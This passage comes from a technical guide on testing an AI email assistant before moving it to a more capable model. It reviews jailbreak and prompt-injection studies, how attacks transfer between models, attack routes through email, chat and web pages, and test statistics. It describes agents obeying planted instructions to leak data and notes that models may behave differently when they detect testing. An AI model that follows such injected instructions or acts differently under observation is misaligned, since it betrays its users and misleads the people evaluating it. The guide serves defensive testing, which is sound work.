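| Direct request | 75.7% | 18.6% |
| Optimized string of characters (GCG) | 68.6% | 58.6% |
| Readable prompt, improved automatically (AutoDAN) | 65.7% | 85.7% |
| Elaborate template plus an optimized ending (SimpleAdaptive) | 80.0% | 94.3% |

The larger model was much better at refusing a plain request but more vulnerable to the last two attacks. Wang and colleagues think this is because it understood those attacks better. They also scored how relevant the replies were to the attacker's goal. The model families that seemed most resistant to complex attacks gave the least relevant replies, which suggests they had lost track of the request rather than refused it. If an attack fails on the email assistant's small model, the developer should therefore check whether the model refused or just got confused, because a confused reply is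 no evidence that the production model will resist.

*Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025) reports a similar result for a jailbreak that depends on the model's reasoning. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones from the same family, by an average of 8 to 12 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

Two studies from November 2026 found no clear ordering by size. Wu and colleagues built attacks separately for each open model, and success peaked at 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma, with lower rates for smaller and larger models in each family. Niloy and Rahaman found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success and concluded that size doesn't predict robustness. That conclusion is too strong because, with only seven models, a correlation has to be about −0.79 or stronger to be statistically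 significant, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit of size.

### Attack and defence as models grow

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems by training their own versions of models from the same family. Most of their tests used classifiers, which choose between two labels, so there was no dispute over whether an attack had succeeded. Their Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the input to make the model choose the wrong label.

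In models without any safety training, larger size was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, the main attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam emails, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

The researchers then tried adversarial training: attacking the model, adding the attacked examples to its training data with the correct labels, training it again and repeating the process. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed more computing power to reach the same level, because each example takes more computation to process, but they needed fewer examples. Howe and colleagues suspect that this is why Qwen2.5 chat models, which had already had safety training, were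 steadily better at refusing harmful requests under attack as their size increased.

Large models also stayed better protected when the attack changed slightly. After training on attack strings at the end of the input, they kept most of their protection against strings placed 90% of the way through, while small models kept less. No model kept much protection when the string was at the start.

The study also compared the computing power that each side needs. For a given model, the attacker's cost of keeping a 2% success rate roughly followed

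A = k × Dᵇ

where A is the computing power spent on the attack, D is the amount spent on adversarial training, and k and b are constants. For every model size tested, b was less than 1. If it were 0.5, for example, doubling the spending on defence would raise the attacker's cost by only 41%. So if both sides double their spending, the attacker gains. But larger models were more expensive to attack for the same defence spending, and if that trend continued, the defender would eventually have the advantage. The models in this test had at most about 12 billion parameters, and the task was spotting spam, so the result is only a hint about frontier models that write replies and use tools.

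### Why the studies disagree

Pal and Wang and colleagues tested the same two Llama models using published jailbreaks that people had written, though Pal also used some other published attacks. Their results hardly look like the same models:

| Attack success rate | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Pal, wrapped requests | 65.6% | 53.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, human-written templates | 7.4% | 16.9% |

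The larger model looks safer in the first study but less safe in the second. The studies used different requests, templates, compression, sampling and judges, so their results don't show which of these differences caused the reversal.

Comparisons between models have the same problem, because other things, such as the model family, change along with size. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), prompt injection worked 47.0% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B, 42.5% on Qwen2.5 14B, and 27.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. Llama is about the same size as the smaller Qwen and was equally accurate on clean prompts, so the family made a bigger difference than doubling the size.

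Safety training varies even within a family. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM. The version with an extra stage of training on preferred answers had an average attack success rate of 60.5%, compared with 41.7% for the other.

The type of attack can matter more than the size of the model. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5 on several prompt injection benchmarks. The attack success rate was 52.6% on one that adds an unrelated task to a document and counts a success if any of six attempts works. It was 0.2% on another, where the attack has to make an agent call a harmful tool. Anyone comparing a small model's result on the first benchmark with a large model's result on the second would greatly overestimate the benefit of size.

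The method used to judge replies can also make one model version look much less secure than another. Niloy and Rahaman first used a simple program that searched each reply for phrases of refusal. It gave Llama 3 8B an attack success rate of 16.8% and Llama 3.1 8B a rate of 40.8%. The program missed many of Llama 3.1's refusals because it recognized only straight apostrophes, and the model often wrote "can't" with a curly one. At least 49 of the 102 attacks the program counted as successful were refused. With a language model as the judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

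People can disagree just as much. Brooker asked two professional pilots to label the same 142 outputs without knowing which came from attacks. One counted 25% of the attacked outputs as failures, and the other 80%. They disagreed about outputs that gave a sound safety verdict but also passed on a false claim from the planted text. The email assistant could do the same by refusing to agree to a price but mentioning a discount the attacker made up. Before comparing the two models, the developer has to decide whether such a reply counts as a successful attack.

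## Testing the production model's attack surface

An application's attack surface is everything an attacker could use to influence it: the text it reads, the tools it can call and the permissions behind those tools. A swap replaces only the model, but developers usually give a more capable model more to read and more to do, so the attack surface grows. Attack tests should start with a list of these inputs, tools and permissions so that testers don't overlook a route.

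### Listing what an attacker can reach

The first half of the list covers every source of outside text. A model processes instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, so it could follow an attacker's instructions in any of this text.

| Source of text | Who can write it | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| New emails | Anyone with the address | No change |
| Earlier messages in a thread | Anyone in the thread | All forty messages, not just the last few |
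| Calendar entries | Anyone who can send Dana an invitation | No change |
| Photos and attachments | Anyone with the address | New |
| Web pages | Anyone with a website, or who can post on one | New |

Some sources are easy to miss. *INFUSE*, which tests agents that work through a command line, hides instructions in file names and program output as well as in documents. For the email assistant, the equivalents would be attachment names and calendar error messages that repeat the title of a rejected invitation.

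The second half is every tool, with its permissions and the worst result of misusing it.

| Tool | Permission now | Worst result | Permission the job needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the calendar | Every detail of every entry | A stranger learns a customer's gate code | Free and busy times |
| Send email | Any address | Private mail goes to a stranger | People already in the thread |
| Change the calendar | Add, move and delete | A week of visits disappears | Add, and ask Dana before moving or deleting |
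| Search the mailbox (new) | All of Dana's mail | The assistant finds private mail and puts it in a reply | The current thread |
| Run code (new) | Dana's files and the internet | Files go to an attacker's website | No internet access |

The worst results usually require two tools, so the developer has to read the rows together. For example, an attacker who starts an email thread is already in it, so limiting replies to people in the thread does little to stop private mail from leaking if the assistant can search the rest of the mailbox.

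On the laptop, the assistant had three sources of text and three tools, which makes nine routes from a source to a tool. It now has five of each, or 25 routes.

### How a more capable model adds to the list

Longer inputs give an attacker more places to hide instructions. The laptop cut off the start of a forty-message thread, so the small model never received the instruction hidden in the first message. The production model reads the whole thread. A developer who recorded that attack as a failure on the laptop hadn't tested whether either model would follow the instruction.

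A text-only model can't test attacks that arrive in images. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. In one exercise, it produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt that included a web address for collecting stolen data. A customer's photo of a delivery note could contain something similar.

If the assistant can run code with internet access, that code can send stolen data out without an email. A test that checks only sent mail would miss the leak.

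Finally, a more capable model can finish longer attacks, because errors add up over an attacker's steps just as they do over Dana's. A model that always obeyed the attacker but got each tool call right only 80% of the time would finish a six-call attack 26% of the time. At 98% per call, it would finish 89% of the time.

The evidence that longer runs are more dangerous is mixed, though. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded more often on models that took more steps to do the same tasks in attack-free runs (a correlation of about 0.50). But within any one model, attacks were no more likely to succeed in longer runs, so the correlation may come from other differences between the models.

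### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) provides some of the best public evidence on how often these attacks work. It describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in late 2025 with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them succeeded.

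In each of 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through a task for a user, and the participant controlled one piece of text the agent was about to read. The attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, even though no data leaks. An attacker could keep Dana from seeing a customer's complaint in the same way, using the permission to mark emails as read, which hardly seems worth listing.

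Attacks worked on every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack on Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results, and on Gemini in all 37.

These rates don't estimate how often Dana's assistant would fail in ordinary use. Participants had an easier task than most real attackers because they could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. The organizers had also asked providers to switch off their extra filters, and most of the models ran without reasoning. On the other hand, the rates include every draft a participant tried, which lowers them. Of the 67,634 attacks participants submitted for judging, 12.8% succeeded.

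A model's general capability was a poor guide to its vulnerability. Models that scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, tended to be slightly harder to attack, but the correlation between score and attack success (−0.31, p = 0.3) could easily be due to chance. With 13 models, only a correlation of about −0.55 or stronger would be statistically significant, so capability could still offer moderate protection that the competition was too small to detect.

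Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often on the more capable models, at 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly notes that Gemini's general abilities had improved dramatically without a similar improvement in its resistance to injection.

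Attack success rates also varied with the kind of work. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents using text tools, 3.1% on agents operating a computer through screenshots, and 2.5% on coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, was more vulnerable with screenshots (16.2%) than with text tools (8.9%). Three of the 13 models couldn't read images, so there were no screenshot results for them.

### Which attacks carry over

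The organizers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, including those the attacks had originally succeeded against. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others 44–81% of the time. Of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, a large open-weight model, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5, but 25–64% worked on more vulnerable models.

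With only 44 attacks from Opus, each of those percentages could be off by up to about 15 points. Participants also adapted attacks from one model to another, which probably made attacks look more transferable than they are. Neither problem would explain such a lopsided result.

Two other studies found the same pattern. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections that beat GPT-5 worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, while many that beat weaker models failed on the strongest ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used agents for email, calendars, banking and travel. Injections optimized on two 4-billion-parameter models didn't carry over to GPT-5. Attacks developed against GPT-5 itself worked about 5% of the time.

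Suppose the developer writes 60 attack emails, revising each one until it works on the small model, and the production model then resists all 60. This is little evidence about the production model's security, because the developer tailored the attacks to a weak model. If the developer had revised them against the production model instead, some might have worked.

Even good attacks become less useful with time. None of the human-written attacks from the competition worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 when Wallace and colleagues replayed them. But GPT-Red, which could revise its attacks in the same scenarios, still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts, although OpenAI had used its attacks in training GPT-5.6.

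The developer therefore needs new attacks written against the production model. Any that work are worth keeping as regression tests. They will probably work on the small model too, so the developer can use them on the laptop to check that the code blocks the harmful call.

Each attack also needs several runs. In the competition, many successful attacks failed when the organizers repeated them on the same model. Even on the Claude and GPT models, only 50% or somewhat more succeeded again. If an attack works half the time, five runs would miss it in only about one case out of 32.

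### Attacks that fail because the model does

Small models sometimes resist jailbreaks only because they get confused, and the same can happen with prompt injection. If an email tells the assistant to find a customer's gate code and send it to a new address, the small model may try to obey but search for the wrong customer or make a mistake in the tool call, so the attack fails.

AgentDojo, the test framework that Hofer and colleagues used, includes a useful check for this. It gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request from the user. If the agent can't do it even then, a failed attack means very little. For the email assistant, the results might be:

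| | Small model | Production model |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the goal when Dana asks | 30 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Completes the goal when an attacker's email asks | 6 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Second row as a share of the first | 20% | 11% |

Attacks on the small model succeeded about twice as often relative to its capabilities, even though its raw attack success rate was lower (6% compared with 10%).

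Limits in the test can also make a model look safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models in *INFUSE*, at 3.2%, but the researchers warn against treating this as evidence of robustness because runs stopped early after hitting a spending limit.

The opposite mistake is to take a completed task as evidence that the attack failed. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of its attacked runs in the same benchmark, but it often treated the planted instructions as part of the job and carried them out too. The assistant could write Dana a good reply to a customer and also forward her mail.

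The developer should record whether each attack's text reached the model, whether the model attempted the harmful call, and whether the code stopped the call. Code can check the outbox, the calendar and the network log. A judge model can help with the rest, but a person should check a sample of its verdicts. In *INFUSE*, human reviewers found 60 runs in which the agent had obeyed the attacker, and the main judge model missed 24 of them. The reviewed sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the judge would probably miss fewer in ordinary use.

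### Planted instructions on real web pages

Being less capable doesn't protect a model when the attacker wants something easy. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected 15,387 instructions that people had planted in real web pages and server responses. They selected 100 distinct instructions and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them, with each page in four formats.

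| Models | Followed the instruction | Pointed it out | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium open models | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large open models | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed models | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The small models followed the instructions most often, even though they also had the most failures. Most failures happened because the page was too long for the model, which doesn't count as resisting the instructions. Without those runs, the rate at which the small models followed the instructions rises to 5.0%.

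This is compatible with the idea that small models' own mistakes protect them. Nearly all of the planted instructions told the model to drop its task and do something else. The most common kind asked for random numbers, which any model can write. None of the models had tools, so the study can't show which would have completed a longer attack. The researchers also searched for known phrases, which would miss subtler attacks. A small model may be easier to fool and still worse at doing what the attacker wants, so its attack success rate could be higher or lower than the production model's.

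Across all the models, 3.9% followed the instruction when the page was plain text, compared with 1.1% when they could see the HTML. For small models, the plain-text figure was 8.0%. Most of the instructions were invisible to human readers, and converting a page to plain text removes the signs that something was hidden. An email assistant that converts HTML emails to plain text to save tokens has the same problem. The developer should remove anything Dana couldn't see in the email before converting it.

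### Differences between input channels

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tests how much an attack's route into an agent matters. The researchers ran the OpenClaw agent on a real server with working email, chat, web access and a cryptocurrency wallet, all of which they controlled. They used 169 attacks to try to make the agent forward private mail, search for wallet details, turn off the firewall, run unsafe code or transfer money.

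| Channel | Attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public code notes (Gist) | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
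| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Group chat failed every time, whichever model was used, because OpenClaw passed a message from anyone in the group to the model as if the user had written it. It marked text from files and emails as tool output instead. If the developer later lets customers reach the assistant through a WhatsApp group, the developer can't use the email results to judge how safe that is.

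The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Fifteen of the 18 attacks that worked on Opus came through group chat. Without them, its rate would be 1.9% instead of 10.7%. The repository figures are also very uncertain, since they come from only four attacks per model.

*INFUSE* found similarly large differences between tasks, which expose an agent to different combinations of files, settings and program output. Average attack success was 51.6% on a technical writing task and 4.6% on an image processing task. The tasks differ in other ways too, so these averages don't show which channels caused the gap.

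Whether an attack works also depends on the software around the model. The same researchers tried 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had worked in one agent program in two others, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% still worked. Chance may explain part of the drop, because the researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded once. Still, the result is a good reason to run attack tests on the finished application, with its own prompt, parser and tools, rather than on the bare model.

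### Choosing an attacker

Writing hundreds of attacks by hand is slow, so developers often have a language model write them. The small local model is the cheapest choice, but probably a poor one.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had models try to jailbreak each other in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that they wouldn't refuse to take part. More capable models, as measured by MMLU-Pro, were better attackers. For each target, the researchers fitted a line of the form

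log-odds of success = a + b × (log-odds of attacker's score − log-odds of target's score)

where a and b are constants for that target. This gives an S-shaped curve. Success is high while the attacker is at least as capable as the target, and drops quickly once the target is ahead. An 8-billion-parameter model attacking a frontier model is far down the curve, so if it finds nothing, that may only show its own weakness.

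The study covers jailbreaks, and its results may not hold for prompt injection. However, Hofer and colleagues found that stronger models also write more effective injections, although some safety-trained models refused to write them. A small model can still become an effective attacker with the right training. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter attacker failed completely when trained directly against frontier models but succeeded after training in stages. An off-the-shelf small model is therefore a poor tester, but the developer shouldn't assume that real attackers with small models are harmless.

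A frontier model is a better choice for writing the attacks. In scenarios from the competition, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when it wrote a single attack, and better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red did better still, but OpenAI hasn't released it. People should write some of the attacks too, because they may think of kinds of attack a model wouldn't try. For instance, someone who knows Dana's business could pose as her usual plant supplier.

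All of this should happen on a test account with invented customers, and with tools that record an email instead of sending it.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the developer makes 300 attack attempts on the production model and none succeeds. The rule for runs without an error, an upper limit of about 3 ÷ n, applies to attacks too. It approximates the exact 95% limit, which is the success rate at which n independent attempts would all fail 5% of the time:

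upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent attempts with no success | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A run of 300 failed attacks is consistent with a success rate of about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This risk is realistic because attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in a competition, and at that rate, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 22% of the time.

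The attempts also have to be independent. Thirty attacks run ten times each make 300 attempts, but a model that has learned to resist an attack will probably resist it all ten times. In the worst case, the developer has only 30 independent results and an upper limit of 9.5% on the attack success rate.

The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones the developer tried, not to new kinds of attack or untested channels. A better attacker could have a much higher success rate. Strong models often detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do.

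Spreading 300 attempts evenly over the assistant's 25 routes would give only 12 per route, which leaves an upper limit of 22% on the attack success rate for each. It is better to concentrate the attempts on the routes where a successful attack would do the most harm. Where even one success would be unacceptable, such as sending a gate code to a stranger, no practical number of tests is enough, and the developer should remove the permission or have the code block the action.

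## How much testing each swap needs, and how to release it

The amount of testing should depend on how different the new model is and how much harm the application could do. For example, an agent moving to a different frontier model needs to be tested against hundreds of new attacks, but an internal tool that changes only its serving software doesn't.

In the table, "200 × 5" means 200 test cases, each run five times on the old model and five times on the new one. Old attacks are ones the developer saved because they once worked, and new attacks are ones written against the new model.

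| What changes | Internal use | Public use | Agent that can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving setup only | 100 × 3 | 200 × 5 | 200 × 10, old attacks |
| Version upgrade | 200 × 3 | 300 × 5, old attacks | 400 × 10, old attacks, 60 new ones per channel |
| Larger model, same family | 200 × 5 | 300 × 5, 60 new attacks | 400 × 10, 100 new attacks per channel |
| Different frontier model | 300 × 5 | 400 × 10, 300 new attacks | 400 × 10, 300 new attacks per channel |

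Internal use means staff read the output and can correct it. An application belongs in the last column if it can send, buy, change or delete something without a person's approval, even if only staff use it.

These numbers come from judgement, not experiments. Statistics can show what a given number of runs will detect, but not how much risk is acceptable. For example, three runs per case can reveal a drop in the average but can't establish that any single case got worse, which is acceptable for an internal tool but not for an agent.

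The order of the rows is also less certain than it looks. Xu and Wu found reliable regressions in all nine of their comparisons between GPT versions, and Chlenski and colleagues found that models from the same family agreed on answers no more than models from different families did. OpenAI tells developers to read its migration guidance even before moving from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol. If a version upgrade changes the output format or how the model interprets instructions, using a lower row is safer.

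### Three plans with prices

A call here is one run of one case, even if it takes several requests. Token counts are averages per call, and the last two rows show what the first full run would cost.

| | 8B model, laptop to server | Summarizer, 8B to 70B | Email assistant, 8B to frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases × runs × models or setups | 200 × 5 × 2 = 2,000 | 300 × 5 × 2 = 3,000 | 400 × 10 × 2 = 8,000 |
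| Attack calls | None | 60 × 5 runs = 300 | 300 × 5 channels = 1,500 |
| Total calls | 2,000 | 3,300 | 9,500 |
| Tokens in and out | 2,000 and 300 | 4,000 and 300 | 5,000 and 500 |
| Cost of the calls | $0.12 | $5 | $330 |
| Cost of a judge model | $12 | $30 | $48 |

**Laptop to server.** Suppose Dana's firm has a help page where an 8-billion-parameter model answers questions about plants. The developer built it with a 4-bit copy on a laptop and is moving it to a server with an 8-bit copy. Most of the risk is in the serving setup, so the checks on settings, context limit and chat template come first. About 50 of the 200 questions should be refusal tests, because the two copies are compressed differently.

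The laptop's 1,000 calls take a little over two hours at eight seconds each. The other 1,000 cost about 12 cents on Groq, whose *On-demand Pricing for Tokens-as-a-Service* lists Llama 3.1 8B at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output. A developer who rents a server should run the tests there instead, since Groq's setup is different. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of an H100 at $1.17 an hour for a large cloud company that owns it. Renting one costs more, but an hour or two should be enough.

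**Summarizer.** The second plan moves a public summarizing service from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.3 70B. Groq lists the larger model at $0.59 and $0.79, and CloudZero, a company that tracks cloud costs, gives the same figures. The 3,000 ordinary calls cost $4.23, and the attacks add $0.78.

Grading the summaries costs more than generating them. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, has to read each document as well as its summary, and it costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Grading 3,000 summaries costs about $30, or $15 through Anthropic's batch service, which halves the price of requests that can wait. A person also has to grade at least 30 summaries from each model to check the judge. At five minutes each, that takes five hours, and paying for that time is easily the largest expense in this plan.

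A cheaper host would save very little on the tests. DeepInfra offers the 70B model at $0.10 and $0.32 as *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-Turbo*, but the company says this 8-bit copy is slightly less accurate. If the developer plans to release that copy, it is the one to test.

**Email assistant.** The third plan has 8,000 ordinary calls, and the small model handles half of them on the laptop. The other 4,000 and the 1,500 attacks go to Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At those prices, each call costs about 6 cents. That is twice the average in the earlier capability profile, because the test suite has a disproportionate share of long threads and multi-step tasks.

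The whole swap costs more than the $378 for the first run. In the earlier example, each of the 46 emails that looked worse needed 50 more runs per model, which adds 4,600 calls. The developer then changed the prompt and the parser, so the 400 cases and the attacks have to run again on the new model, which adds another 5,500 calls.

| Stage | Calls | Cost, including the judge |
|---|---|---|
| First full run | 9,500 | $378 |
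| More runs of the doubtful cases | 4,600 | $166 |
| Full run after the fixes | 5,500 | $354 |
| Total | 19,600 | $898 |

OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, which would make the calls 25% more expensive. But the assistant may not need a model of this class. Anthropic recommends starting with Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, and at Opus's price of $4 and $20, the total would fall to about $500.

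For an agent whose tasks cost $1 each, the same plan would cost more than $13,000. The developer would then have to cut some of the testing, and should start with the extra runs of easy cases. The critical cases and the attacks on the most dangerous tools should keep all their runs.

### What to run on every change, every night and before a swap

The full plan is too slow and expensive to run often, so the developer needs a smaller set of tests for ordinary days.

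| When | What runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every code change | Scripted replies for the parser, retries and permissions, plus a few emails on the small model | Nothing |
| Every prompt change, and every night | 100 emails and 20 old attacks, once each on the production model | $7.20 |
| Before a swap | The full plan, with load tests and new attacks | About $900 |

If the developer makes ten code changes a day, running the 120 production tests after each one would cost $72 a day. Running them once a night instead would save about $65 a day. But a change could break something in the morning and go unnoticed until the next day, when any of the ten changes could be responsible. That risk is acceptable for code that the scripted replies already cover.

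The small model is a poor guide to how prompt changes affect the production model, so an edit to the prompt or to a tool description should trigger the production tests straight away.

Single runs cause false alarms. If each of the 100 emails has a true pass rate of 99%, at least one will fail on 63% of nights, and the developer will soon stop paying attention to failures. The test program should rerun each failed email ten times and report it only if it keeps failing. A slow decline of a point or two in the pass rate won't show up in one night, so it also helps to compare monthly totals.

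Waiting until the next swap to write new attacks saves the most work, but any tool or source of text added in the meantime goes untested. The developer should write new attacks for each addition, even if the model stays the same.

### Fixing the model version

These results apply only to the version the developer tested, so the released application should request that exact version. Some providers put a date in the model's name to identify the version, but newer names often lack one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the default snapshot as `gpt-6-astra`, and Anthropic's name for Fable 5.2 is `claude-fable-5-2`.

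The distinction can matter. One thread on OpenAI's developer forum concerns a regression in non-English voice agents between `gpt-realtime-mini` and a dated version of the same model. Another is titled "Model automatic change with no conf change". These are individual complaints and don't show how common the problem is, but the nightly tests would give the developer some warning if it occurred.

The developer should keep the sampling settings fixed too, but not every provider allows this. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature, top-p and top-k as removed from the October 21, 2026 version of its API, where a request that includes them returns an error. Earlier versions return the error only when a request to a newer model sets one of them to a non-default value. Test code that worked with the small model could therefore fail on every email when the developer points it at Claude.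 The developer can avoid this by leaving the settings out for that provider and relying on repeated runs.

### Pass criteria in writing

GitLab, which hosts software projects and sells AI coding features, publishes some of its plans for model swaps. It set three conditions for moving a feature from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 in May 2025. Compared with the old model, the new one had to score at least as well on 200 examples from SWE-bench and fail to produce code no more often. It also had to get a positive "vibe check" from GitLab staff after a week of use.

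Writing these conditions down beforehand is better than deciding afterwards, but the first condition is weaker than it sounds. If the old model solves 60% of such problems and the new one really solves 55%, the new one would still match or beat the old one's score about 15% of the time, assuming their failures are independent. A template doesn't guarantee that anyone will write the criteria. GitLab's *Claude 4.0 Sonnet Root Cause Analysis Rollout Plan* still has the instruction "Add a list of success criteria" instead of a list.

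Medicine has a more formal version. A company that sells an AI-based medical device in the United States may need a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it changes the device. It can avoid this for changes it planned in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says the plan should have three parts:

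1. A description of the specific changes the company intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria set in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the company will reduce the risks.

The FDA issued the current version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens describes the same three parts and the same emphasis on criteria set in advance. The guidance's recommendations aren't legally binding, but it cites rules that are.

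Two of its details would improve almost any swap. Under the 2024 text, companies should compare a changed device with the original version as well as the latest one. Suppose an update to the email assistant passes if accuracy drops by no more than two points, and five updates in a row each lower it by one point. All five pass, but the assistant is now five points less accurate than the version Dana first agreed to use. The developer can catch this by keeping the first version's results and comparing each update with them.

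If a change misses its criteria, the company should record the failure and not make the change. It can test again only if it finds a cause of the failure that is unrelated to the plan. Without this rule, a developer could repeat the test until it passed. A bad model with a 20% chance of passing each test by luck has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

The FDA's approach doesn't translate directly to language models. It describes changes such as retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting a device to a subgroup of patients. Replacing the model with another company's is a much larger change, and a manufacturer shouldn't assume that a plan made under this approach could cover it.

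### Shadow tests when the assistant has tools

In a shadow test, the application sends copies of real requests to the new model without showing users its answers. The test finds problems that nobody thought to cover in the test suite. OpenAI's similar but less demanding migration advice is to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, speed and cost before switching.

This is simple for a summarizer, but the email assistant can take actions. If the shadow copy has working tools, hiding its answers from Dana doesn't stop it from writing to her customers. Even read-only tools can give misleading results.

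| Tool | What could go wrong | What to use in the shadow test |
|---|---|---|
| Send email | The customer gets two replies | A tool that records the email and reports success |
| Change the calendar | One customer has two visits | A private copy of the calendar |
| Look up the calendar | The live assistant has just booked the slot, so it looks taken | The calendar as it was when the email arrived |
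| Search the mailbox | The shadow copy finds the live assistant's reply and repeats it | Only mail that had arrived by then |
| Open a web link | The link confirms an order or cancels a subscription | A saved copy of the page, or nothing |

The shadow copy should look up visits in the same private calendar where it makes changes. Otherwise it could move a visit, find it still in the old place and move it again. The shadow copy also shouldn't have a password for sending mail or changing the real calendar, so that if the recording tool has a bug, an email fails to send instead of reaching a customer.

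The shadow test sends Dana's mail to an outside company for the first time. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. Dana should agree to both before the shadow test, not just before the release.

At 50 emails a day, two weeks of shadow testing covers 700 emails. If emails are independent, a fault that affects one in 200 has a 97% chance of turning up at least once. But the test can't show how customers would respond to the new model, because their next messages answer the old one. The two models' first replies in each thread can be compared fairly, but the comparison becomes less fair for later replies.

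### Releasing to a few users first

The next step is to let the new model answer some real users. GitLab's *Model Migration Process* does this with feature flags, switches that turn a feature on or off for chosen users. A team turns on the flag for a small percentage of users, watches performance, and gradually raises the percentage. If something goes wrong, the team turns off the flag.

Under GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide*, the team that built the feature gets the new model first, then all GitLab staff, then everyone. The team can exempt selected customers before the last stage. GitLab also tells the team to check before the rollout that the provider can handle the number of requests. When a flag switches the default model, GitLab wants a developer to be available for at least two hours afterward.

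If the email assistant had a thousand users like Dana, 1% of them would be ten people with 500 emails a day between them. A fault that affects one email in 200 would have a 92% chance of appearing on the first day, but one that affects one email in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance. A first day without faults is therefore weak evidence that there are no rare and serious failures. The developer should also assign whole accounts to one model or the other, because if two models take turns in the same thread, one may contradict a promise in the other's email.

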